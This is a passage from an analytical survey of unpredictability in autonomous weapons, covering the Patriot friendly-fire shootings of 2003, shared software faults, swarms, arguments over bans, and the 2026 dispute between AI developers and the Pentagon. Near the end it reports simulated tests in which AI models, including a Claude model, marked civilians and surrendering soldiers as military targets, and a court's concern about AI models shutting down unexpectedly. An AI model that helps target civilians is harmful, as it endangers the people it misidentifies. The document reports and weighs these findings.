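Such accidents can be inevitable and still be rare. If a combination of events has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each mission, an army that flies 1,000 missions has only a 0.1 percent chance of encountering it. Perrow's theory implies that designers cannot reliably calculate the rate if it depends on combinations they have not thought of. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions after the first,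 so the engineers were probably closer.

### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers point to *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous systems for long periods with very few accidents. In *Patriot Wars*, the psychologist Hawley (2017) gives the examples of air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their staff stay wary when things are going well, look for small errors and learn from near misses.

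Scharre describes SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which covers design, materials, construction and testing. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more over the next 40 years. In 2003 an admiral told Congress that the Navy had lost one since 1963, which the programme had not certified. Submarines improved in other ways over those decades, so SUBSAFE may not account for the whole change, but the change is too large to explain by luck.

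Perrow accepted that efforts to reduce failures help "a great deal" but thought they would not be enough for some systems. He advised weighing the worst accident a system could cause against what would be lost without it. By that standard, a single munition with one warhead may be tolerable even if no one can foresee its failures, while a large fleet with the same software may not be.

Scharre doubts that many armed forces could match the Navy's programme across all their autonomous weapons. Soviet and Russian submarines, for instance, have had a far higher accident rate. Hawley adds that several of these organisations needed distinct subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent organisations.

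### One fault in many weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that could attack enemy radars with the same sensor and targeting software. Two of them, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, exist. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew have to launch it at a known or likely radar. If the software mistakes a civilian object for a radar, that object has to be close to the missile's path, and the crew can stop launching more missiles. The Harpy can also strike only once, but it can search for more than two and a half hours, which gives it more chances to find a wrong target. The crew may also be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air.

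The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. If a person has to approve each target, a software fault might cause one bad strike before the operator noticed and refused to approve the next one. Without that approval, the drone could continue making bad strikes until it had no missiles left.

Scharre defines a weapon's *damage potential* as the harm it could do before anyone can correct it. Armies have to add up this potential across all weapons of the same type, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them.

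Weapons that share a fault can all fail on the same day, even if the average number of failures is no higher. Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of attacking friendly troops. If the failures are independent, the army suffers one wrong attack a day on average, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about 1 in 10 million. If all the weapons instead share a single fault, which some condition triggers on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 1,000 weapons attack friendly troops on that day.

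Eight F-22 fighters had a similar failure on their first deployment to the Pacific. According to a retired general whom Scharre cites, all their onboard computer systems shut down when they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software.

### The Tornado

The best-documented accidents with a highly automated weapon involve Patriot, an American air-defence system. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied the 2003 shootings for the US Army Research Laboratory. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

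During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights (Defense Science Board, 2005). Nathan White, a US Navy lieutenant and pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003).

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March. As the aircraft began to descend, the battery's computer classified it as an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply. The crew fired in what they took to be self-defence, killing the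 Tornado's pilot and navigator.

Several safeguards should have prevented this:

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the shot |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to match a descending jet |
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about |
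| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes for it |
| Information from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Flight procedures | They did not take the Patriots' positions into account |
| The Patriot crew | Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system |

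The British board of inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. It also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The crew might have had time to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the screen.

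According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

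### The F/A-18

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 (Bertuccelli, 2004). The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

Hawley explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders added their own safeguard by keeping the launchers on standby while leaving the rest of the system in automatic mode. The system could then track and select targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave the commanders a chance to check the target again.

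On 2 April, Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit an F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

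Accounts differ on why the missile hit that aircraft. Hawley thinks the missile switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Scharre mentions the same possibility but says Army investigators had no firm explanation. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an incoming missile.

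An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to.

### What the armed forces changed

The Air Force immediately took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles during the invasion. This prevented further accidents, but Hawley points out that a crew facing a ballistic missile often has too little time to ask for permission. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

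The Defense Science Board found that the identification equipment performed very poorly, that the air-defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot operated too automatically for the conditions. It recommended giving operators more control. The Army revised the software, added oversight to the chain of command and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The Royal Air Force decided to check each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and to modify the Tornado so that any failure of that equipment would trigger a cockpit warning.

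These changes did not fully solve the problem. When the Army tested the revised software in 2006, Hawley's team saw frequent simulated shootings of friendly aircraft. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that the Army had not substantially lengthened the crews' training. He also said that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations.

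### What the shootings show

A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so Patriot was not operating as an autonomous weapon. The second shooting was closer to an autonomous attack, because the system fired in automatic mode and the tactical director had not intended to attack.

The operators' task was to catch the computer's mistakes, but they saw the battle mainly through the computer. As MIT Technology Review explains, the control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. An operator who sees a missile icon and has no other information has no good grounds for disagreeing. Premise 1, that safeguards act on the machine's own picture of the situation, therefore also applies to human supervisors who have no other picture. The operators' training made this worse. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that attributed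 the loss of some aircraft-tracking skills to 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

Scharre views human involvement more favourably. People failed to prevent either shooting, but they stopped the system afterwards. A version without supervision might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is conjecture, but Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in exercises. However, ten days passed between the two shootings, and the supervisors' remedy for the first contributed to the second.

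He also argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. If Central Command's account is right, the crews at three sites made the same mistake at once on 2 April. People with the same training and displays may be less varied than he assumes.

Many of the problems were known in advance. Operational tests had revealed Patriot's classification errors, exercises had shown that the identification equipment worked badly, and Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. A better-run organisation could probably have saved the Tornado. Its loss also depended on a faulty transponder and missing codes, so it was partly an ordinary breakdown rather than residual unpredictability.

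The loss of the F/A-18 supports premise 4 better. The standby setting and the automatic mode both worked as designed, but they became dangerous when combined with a false track and an ambiguous order. Hawley says specialists can predict very well what kinds of error such systems will produce, but not how many there will be or when they will occur. So engineers may understand every factor in an accident and still not foresee the combination.

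### Swarms

A *swarm* is a group of weapons that exchange information and adjust to one another. Kayser and Pletsch list swarms among the developments that make it harder for users to know where and when an attack will happen.

Suppose each drone in a swarm can be searching, attacking or returning. Ten drones have 59,049 possible combinations of states, and a hundred have more than 10⁴⁷. Testers cannot try them all, but they may not need to, because a group's behaviour can be easier to predict than that of its members. If a hundred drones spread evenly over an area, a commander can forecast how much of it they will cover without knowing where each one will fly. But a single drone could still strike a tractor, and the commander cannot tell from the coverage forecast which one will.

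Safeguards for a swarm may depend on communication. If the crew launch ten munitions with the claiming rule, one attacks the tank and the other nine attack whatever else scores above 0.9. The designers could limit the group to three attacks in the valley, with each munition counting the attacks the others report. But if an enemy jams the radio, each munition counts only its own attack, and all ten may strike. A fixed allocation before launch would avoid this, but the munitions could no longer respond to what they found.

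### Opposing systems

Two opposing weapons can interact in ways that neither side has tested. Suppose one country's patrol drone locks its radar on to any aircraft within 10 kilometres to identify it, and the other country's drone treats a radar lock as the start of an attack and fires. Both rules are defensible, and both may have passed every test. If the two drones meet near the border, they may start a battle within seconds. The encounter between the F-16 and the Patriot battery followed the same pattern, although a pilot decided to fire and the two were on the same side.

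Neither country can test for this properly, because each keeps its software secret from the other. Publishing the rules might prevent an accidental battle, but it would also show the enemy how to trigger or avoid an attack. This secrecy is the strongest support for premise 4, because a country cannot learn its rival's rules by improving its own tests. Engineers can still simulate many plausible opponents, which would reveal the radar problem if they thought to include it.

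Scharre uses the stock market as a comparison. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. According to US regulators, an automated program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs then drove prices down further. Others dispute this explanation, and prosecutors later charged a trader with manipulating the market. Regulators responded with more *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when a price falls too quickly. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015, but armies have no regulator who can halt a battle in the same way.

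Field experience with opposing systems is harder to interpret than market data. Ukrainian drones are well documented to have crashed in the Baltic states in March 2026, but it remains unverified whether Russia diverted them on purpose. If Russian interference caused the crashes, the drones' receivers and the Russian transmitters both worked normally, and their interaction sent explosives into countries that were not fighting. The crashes are evidence about navigation under attack, but they do not show how weapons that select their own targets behave when they encounter each other.

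### More time to intervene

Designers can loosen the coupling by adding a pause between detection and attack. In the American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, the computer marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms every target before the guns fire. Scharre compares this operator to a circuit breaker, because one error does not lead automatically to the next. A pause is dangerous when many missiles arrive together, which is why Patriot has an automatic mode. A pause can also introduce a new fault, as the standby setting did in 2003.

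*Staggered release* limits the harm from a shared fault. If 100 munitions have the same flaw, launching them all at once exposes people on the ground to 100 failures, compared with five if the crew launch five, check the results and stop when something goes wrong. But if each flight takes 40 minutes, launching all 100 in groups of five takes more than 13 hours. The method fails if the crew cannot see what the munitions hit, or if the condition that triggers the fault appears only after the early groups have succeeded.

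Human supervision works best when the supervisor has time and independent knowledge. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five, and he correctly reported a malfunction. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less information and believed they were the target.

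Long quiet periods also wear supervisors down. An Army general described the job to Hawley's colleagues as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better training and shorter shifts may help, but Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

If the supervisor loses contact, the weapon has to follow a rule set beforehand. Scharre distinguishes three types of weapon by this rule. A *fail-safe* weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A *fail-dangerous* one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a *fail-deadly* one may attack new targets on its own. The fail-safe weapon is the safest for bystanders, but an enemy can protect any unapproved target by jamming the link.

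### The record of defensive weapons

At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire at incoming missiles or rockets without waiting for approval. Scharre explains that people can control them fairly well because they protect bases and vehicles with people in them, and because the operators can physically switch them off even if the software stops responding. The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements against missiles in 2003 successful and the ninth probably so.

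Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, but this was only about 1 in 20,000 coalition flights. A defensive weapon may therefore seem safe for years because few friendly aircraft come near it, then become dangerous in a busy war without any change to its software.

An air-defence system can also fail by not firing. In 1991 a software fault kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile. According to a government report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the error in the system's tracking calculation grew the longer it ran. Air-defence systems have advantages that a loitering munition flying far from its crew lacks, so their record is weak evidence that such a munition would be safe.

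## Whether the remaining unpredictability is acceptable

Even if the argument for a lasting limit is sound and every autonomous weapon will occasionally do something nobody foresaw, an army may still be entitled to use one. Surgeons operate although some patients die for reasons nobody could have predicted, and gunners fire shells that sometimes land in the wrong place. Both supporters and opponents therefore need a further premise about which risks people may impose on others.

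### The comparison with soldiers

Arkin compares autonomous weapons with the people they would replace:

1. Soldiers make mistakes and commit crimes, and armies send them into battle anyway.
2. A machine could do better than soldiers on average, at least at some tasks.
3. If one way of fighting wrongly harms fewer people than another, an army may use it even if it is imperfect.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about soldiers. Arkin expects machines to do better, partly because they don't act out of fear or revenge and need not protect themselves. A robot can therefore hold fire while a target is uncertain. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt (2022) go further and argue that armies have a duty to use such weapons in some situations. They also point out that nobody demands an unconditional ban on self-driving cars because of the technology's present limits.

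But autonomous weapons lack the kind of evidence available for self-driving cars. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article developed from his testimony to the CCW, Wallach accepts that researchers can show self-driving cars are likely to cause far fewer deaths than human drivers. He expects similar figures for combat to be harder to collect and less convincing. Cars with and without drivers use the same streets, but nobody has comparable records of soldiers and autonomous weapons in the same battles.

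Without comparable conditions, a worse machine can appear better. In this invented example, the machine makes twice as many mistakes as the soldiers both by day and by night:

| | Wrong attacks per 10,000 decisions by day | Wrong attacks per 10,000 decisions at night | Share of decisions at night | Overall wrong attacks per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1 | 40 | 50% | 20.5 |
| Machine | 2 | 80 | 10% | 9.8 |

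The machine's overall record is less than half as bad because its users mostly sent it out in daylight.

Wallach suggests that realistic simulations might show machines outperforming people. Both could be put through the same scenes, which would allow a fair comparison of their mistakes. Simulations would reveal much less about war crimes, because a soldier in a simulator does not feel the anger of one who has just watched a friend die. This makes the advantage Arkin expects from a machine without anger especially hard to measure.

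*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* rejects direct comparisons between a machine and a soldier, because people maintain the machine, prepare it for the mission and choose where to send it. It recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. The two comparisons could give different results. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks a year with soldiers, and 2 percent of them hit the wrong target. With machines, the error rate drops to 1 percent, but commanders order 3,000 attacks because they no longer risk their own troops. The number of wrong attacks then rises from 20 to 30. Wallach fears that some governments may also start wars more readily if few of their soldiers will die. However, this objection applies to any weapon that keeps its users out of danger, including long-range missiles.

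An average can also hide a rare disaster, particularly when many weapons share a fault. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten people a year. The machines that replace them kill two in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that a shared fault kills 500 more. The machines' long-run average is seven deaths a year (2 + 0.01 × 500), still fewer than ten. But there is an 82 percent chance that 20 years will pass without the disaster, during which everyone would believe the average was two.

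Arkin's defenders can reply that human failures are correlated too. A unit may commit a massacre because its commander ordered it, and the Patriot crews at three sites apparently made the same mistake at once. Defenders could also demand a safety margin, such as requiring a machine's measured error rate to be a tenth of the soldiers'. A margin would help with ordinary errors, but it would not reveal a shared fault that has never appeared.

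Even if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, a moral objection remains, because the people they kill by mistake may not be the people soldiers would have killed. A machine might mistake a farmer's tractor for a tank and kill him, when a human gunner might not have fired. Wallach adds that a violation of humanitarian law must outweigh any calculation of total benefit. But the law does not treat every mistaken death as a violation. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and using a machine that makes fewer mistakes might be one.

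The comparison is therefore a good reason to allow a machine that has proved better at a particular task under realistic conditions, but so far it is mainly a reason to test machines under those conditions.

### Payload and programs that change themselves

Wallach's case for prohibition starts from a common definition of risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. He argues that:

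1. Every complex autonomous weapon has some probability of acting in an unforeseen way.
2. The consequences grow with the power of its munitions, so the risk grows even if the probability stays the same.
3. For the most powerful munitions, the risk is unacceptable.
4. A weapon that alters its own programming is also unacceptable, because nobody can retest it each time it changes.

A weapon with a larger payload must fail less often to keep the same expected death toll, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a robot with a machine gun has a 1-in-1,000 chance per mission of a failure that kills five people. The expected toll is 0.005 deaths per mission. An autonomous submarine whose failure would kill 500,000 people has the same expected toll only if its chance of failure is 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 million missions without a failure to support that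 figure at 95 percent confidence. No navy could run that many, so it would have to rely on theory to estimate the chance of failure.

This supports a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, but it has little bearing on a munition with one small warhead. Wallach told the delegates that states might differ on how much risk they would accept, and in his article he expects military planners to accept the less powerful weapons. He also warns that even a low-risk autonomous weapon will occasionally start or escalate a conflict. If he is right, the consequences of using a weapon can far exceed the damage its warhead does.

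The objection to self-altering programs also applies only to some weapons, because developers can freeze the software before launch. Soldiers are also allowed to learn during a war, but they mostly learn one at a time, and an officer can ask them what they have concluded. Developers, however, can copy a harmful change in a program into every weapon of the same model.

To justify a broader ban, *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* adds the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about humans. Wallach has called offensive weapons that do so *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He would require a person to authorise each lethal attack in real time. He accepts exceptions for defences against unmanned missiles and considers others, such as for weapons that attack only unmanned submarines. Anyone who wants an exception would have to ensure that the weapon is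 controllable and its users are accountable.

The principle that a machine should not choose whom to kill does not depend on unpredictability, because it would apply even to a perfectly predictable machine. The argument from risk therefore supports a ban on the most dangerous weapons, while the argument from principle supports a ban on nearly all autonomous weapons that kill people.

Galliott and colleagues object that a ban would backfire. They argue that states do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, that inspectors would struggle to detect one, and that developers might continue in secret while careful states lost the chance to set standards. Wallach concedes much of this because the difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a few lines of code. He replies that a ban also works by making a weapon disreputable. Iraq and Syria used chemical weapons despite the ban,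 but other states did not adopt them in response.

### Missiles, mines and artillery

Armies already use weapons with uncertain effects. An anti-radiation missile generally attacks the strongest radio source in the area it searches, and it usually cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* calls an attack on a civilian transmitter "predictable misbehavior". On this view, the missile behaved as expected, and the people who fired it into an area with civilian transmitters are at fault.

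The article also considers a trench that contains only enemy soldiers. Gunners who fire at such a trench make no further judgements while the shells are in the air. The article suggests that using an autonomous weapon confined to the trench for a short time may be no worse than shelling it.

Wallach's example shows how hard it is to separate new weapons from old ones. Engineers load a four-legged robot with explosives and program it to walk to a military outpost and blow itself up. While it is walking, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. Wallach wants someone to inspect the site before the explosion, but admits that his objection also applies to many cruise missiles. A ban on all weapons whose effects users cannot predict exactly would cover much of an ordinary arsenal.

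A supporter of prohibition can answer that this uncertainty differs in kind from a gunner's. If nearly all of a gunner's shells land within 200 metres of where he aims, he knows that a school 5 kilometres away is almost certainly safe. A munition that mistakes a tractor for a tank may strike anywhere in its search area, so its crew do not know whom they are endangering. The difference shrinks as the crew narrow the search area and disappears in the trench.

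Long use of a weapon also does not prove that it is acceptable. Armies laid anti-personnel landmines for decades before most states agreed to ban them, largely because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Comparison with other weapons therefore shows that uncertain effects alone do not make a weapon unacceptable, but it does not settle whether a particular autonomous weapon is acceptable, as artillery is, or unacceptable, as landmines are.

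### Who can answer for an unforeseen attack

Opponents of these weapons also argue from responsibility:

1. Someone should be able to answer for each wrongful death in war.
2. People can rightly take the blame only for what they intended or could have foreseen.
3. Nobody could have foreseen some of the attacks that an autonomous weapon will make.
4. The machine cannot take the blame.

So some deaths would have nobody to answer for them. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

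Wallach calls it immoral to delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. Punishing a munition would achieve nothing, and its programmers may have worked carefully years before the attack.

The usual reply is that a commander can foresee a risk without foreseeing the event. A driver who sets out with worn brakes is to blame for the crash, even though he could not have known where it would happen. Similarly, a commander who knows that about one strike in 50 will hit the wrong vehicle can be held responsible for accepting that risk. This reply closes most of the responsibility gap, because the commander only needs to have known roughly how often and in what ways the weapon fails.

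Accepting a known risk does not make a commander responsible for a mistaken estimate that everyone had good reason to trust. Suppose careful tests put a weapon's error rate at 1 in 10,000, but in the valley where it is used, low winter sun on wet tarpaulins makes hay carts look like tanks, and the true rate is 1 in 50. The commander accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000, so it would be unfair to blame him for the larger one.

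Deaths for which no one is to blame already happen in war, for instance when a shell with a hidden defect falls short. Someone who accepts those deaths can hardly object to autonomous weapons merely because they might cause another. But if these weapons made such deaths common, armies would have a reason to stay ignorant, since a commander who never asked for a weapon to be tested in winter could say that he had no warning. Commanders could remove that excuse by accepting a duty to investigate, which would make them responsible for failing to ask.

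Naming a responsible person beforehand, as Arkin's responsibility advisor does, is a weaker remedy. Wallach observes that when a joint system of people and software fails, people usually blame the humans because they see them as the part that should have adapted. He cites an unmanned Global Hawk aircraft that veered off a runway in 1999 amid confusion between its operators and its software, causing $5.3 million in damage. Naming someone in advance may therefore identify a person to punish without giving that person any more control. A state could also compensate victims' families whether or not anyone was at fault, which would help them but would not settle who was to blame.

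### Managing the risk

Blanchard and colleagues propose judging each weapon in its setting, using a framework adapted from climate risk assessment. An assessor starts with four factors. The *hazard* is what can cause harm, such as the payload or an easily fooled classifier. *Exposure* covers the people and things within reach of the hazard. *Vulnerability* is how badly the hazard could affect them, and *response* covers measures that reduce the risk, such as geofences, time limits and audits.

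From these factors, the assessor estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, then looks up the combination in a table. Blanchard and colleagues give this illustration:

| Severity of harm | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
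| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The assessor also has to judge how strong the evidence is, because a low probability based on weak evidence can count as much as a higher one based on strong evidence.

The munition over the valley searches for tanks for forty minutes. The hazard is a trained classifier with one warhead, and the exposed people are a few farmers on tractors, who are vulnerable because they have no warning or shelter. The response is a geofence, a timer and a threshold of 0.9. If the assessor rates a strike on a tractor as serious, and summer tests suggest a 10 percent chance of one on this mission, the risk falls in the table's negligible category.

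The table's first column is too wide for weapons, because it treats a 1 in 10 chance of killing a farmer the same as a 1 in 10,000 chance. Few people would call a 1 in 10 chance negligible. Blanchard and colleagues present the table only as a starting point and discuss replacing its boxes with continuous scales, which would deal with this problem.

The assessor then notices that the valley is under snow, while all the tests took place over green fields. The evidence is weak, so the assessor moves the mission one column to the right, and this judgement alone changes the risk rating from negligible to high.

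To reduce the risk, the crew limit the search to five minutes over a road they have been watching. New tests over snow put the chance of a wrong strike at 1 percent. The risk is again negligible, and there is now strong evidence for that.

One way to handle the remaining unpredictability comes from British safety law, which requires operators to keep risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Regulators treat some risks as unacceptable and others as broadly acceptable. They tolerate the risks in between only if the operator has made every reasonable improvement, meaning every improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Taddeo and colleagues propose adapting this standard to unpredictable AI in national security, accepting less risk where the system's decisions have a higher impact. They say the standard would not be enough by itself.

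Suppose the 1 percent risk falls in the middle tier, and a second sensor would cut it to 0.2 percent for $5,000 per munition. For 1,000 munitions, the army would spend $5 million to prevent eight wrong strikes, or $625,000 each. An army that spends more than this to save one of its own soldiers could hardly call that cost unreasonable. If a third sensor at the same price cut the risk from 0.2 to 0.15 percent, each wrong strike prevented would cost $10 million. Under ALARP, the army would then have to decide by judgment rather than arithmetic whether that cost is grossly disproportionate.

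Blanchard and colleagues also compare the risk with what the mission would achieve. They borrow a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which in simplified notation is

R = (I × a) / (C × b)

I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how important the military purpose is in this situation. The weights a and b represent how much people value the principle and the military interest in general. A higher R favours protecting the principle. The paper gives no numbers, because any choice could look arbitrary.

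Suppose the two weights are equal and I is 2. If the tank is about to shell a town, C might be 4, making R 0.5, which favours the attack. If the tank is parked in a depot, C might be 1, making R 2, which favours the farmers. The same munition over the same valley may therefore be acceptable on one day and unacceptable on another. The result also depends on the weights. A government that gave military interests twice the weight would reduce R in the depot case from 2 to 1, a tie.

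### Who sets the tolerance, and for whom

The formula makes the values explicit but doesn't specify whose values should count. Blanchard and colleagues want the international community to set the limits in a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. They acknowledge that this community is harder to define than a national one, and that different regulators may rate the same weapon differently.

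The ALARP standard, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", was developed for factories and similar workplaces. The people at risk there can vote, may benefit from the work, and usually live under the government that regulates it. Farmers living where an autonomous weapon is used may be citizens of the enemy state. If the attacking army decides what is reasonable, it weighs its own money and soldiers against the lives of people who have no say in the decision.

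A defender of the munition can reply that nobody asks civilians for consent under the existing rules either. The rule of proportionality already lets an attacker expose them to some harm, and an army that gives up the munition may shell the valley with artillery instead. This is a fair reply to anyone who would allow the artillery, but it does not show that the attacker should set the limit alone.

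The army could at least ask whether it would launch the same munition over farms in its own country. Blanchard and colleagues also mention the just war principle of *due care*, which obliges soldiers to accept greater risks to reduce the danger to civilians. A commander following this principle could not call a safer method impracticable merely because his troops would have to move closer to the target.

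### Reliability standards for weapons and their users

Any limit on acceptable unpredictability has to be one that testers can check. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a single reliability score for a weapon is misleading. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. Reliability should therefore be measured for a given task, place and user.

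Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that a crew can use a weapon responsibly if they can predict when it will and will not work, even if they cannot explain its software. He compares such weapons with combat animals, whose handlers learn to anticipate their behavior without knowing how their brains work. He also assumes that armies acting in good faith will set their weapons to err toward missing real targets rather than hitting false ones.

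A standard like this might approve a munition for use against tanks on open ground without snow, by crews who have completed a set course. Taddeo and colleagues similarly recommend standards for teams of people and machines instead of the machines alone. A commander could tell from such an approval when not to launch, but could not tell that from a score of 99 percent.

People can remain involved in the use of an autonomous weapon without approving each shot. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* accepts that a weapon may attack without supervision if people have first made sure that the mission will be lawful. It also expects autonomous weapons to need more people than they replace. A machine that replaces one rifleman, for example, might need a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist.

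This standard is the most practical of the proposals because it turns a general argument about autonomous weapons into many smaller ones that tests can inform. But a crew's skill protects people mainly from failures that someone has already noticed, since training can't cover a mistake like the one involving hay carts in winter sun until someone has seen it. The standard also depends on armies providing the training, and the Patriot units' experience gives little reason to assume they will.

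### What AI developers said in 2026

Developers of large AI models had to take a public position on reliability in 2026. *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would accept only models that were accurate, relevant and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already worked for the Pentagon but refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

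In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), justified the limit on weapons on practical grounds, writing that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and did not call them wrong in themselves. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

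ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. Much of the dispute was therefore about who should decide how much unpredictability is acceptable.

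OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but does not say whether its models would be reliable enough for that use. The contract forbids the use only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because US policy does not require a human in the loop, that clause alone might permit some autonomous weapons. OpenAI also relies on running its models only on remote servers, where its staff and software monitor their use. It says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself.

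The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation as unlawful retaliation. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another version, two to one. Anthropic feared that a model might attack when it should not, but the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

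Independent tests support Anthropic's doubts about current models, including its own. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that the evaluation company Vals tested models from eight companies in simulated scenarios. Many models regularly mistook civilians, ambulances, surrendering soldiers and a school in Iran for military targets. Anthropic's models did worst, and OpenAI's were among the best but also made mistakes. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify as targets two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers.

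Anthropic replied that the tests measured image recognition, not performance in a real operation, and repeated that such models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The results do not settle Arkin's comparison, because the published account gives no figures for soldiers looking at the same images. They are also weak evidence about a small classifier trained only to recognise tanks.

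### Factual and moral disagreements

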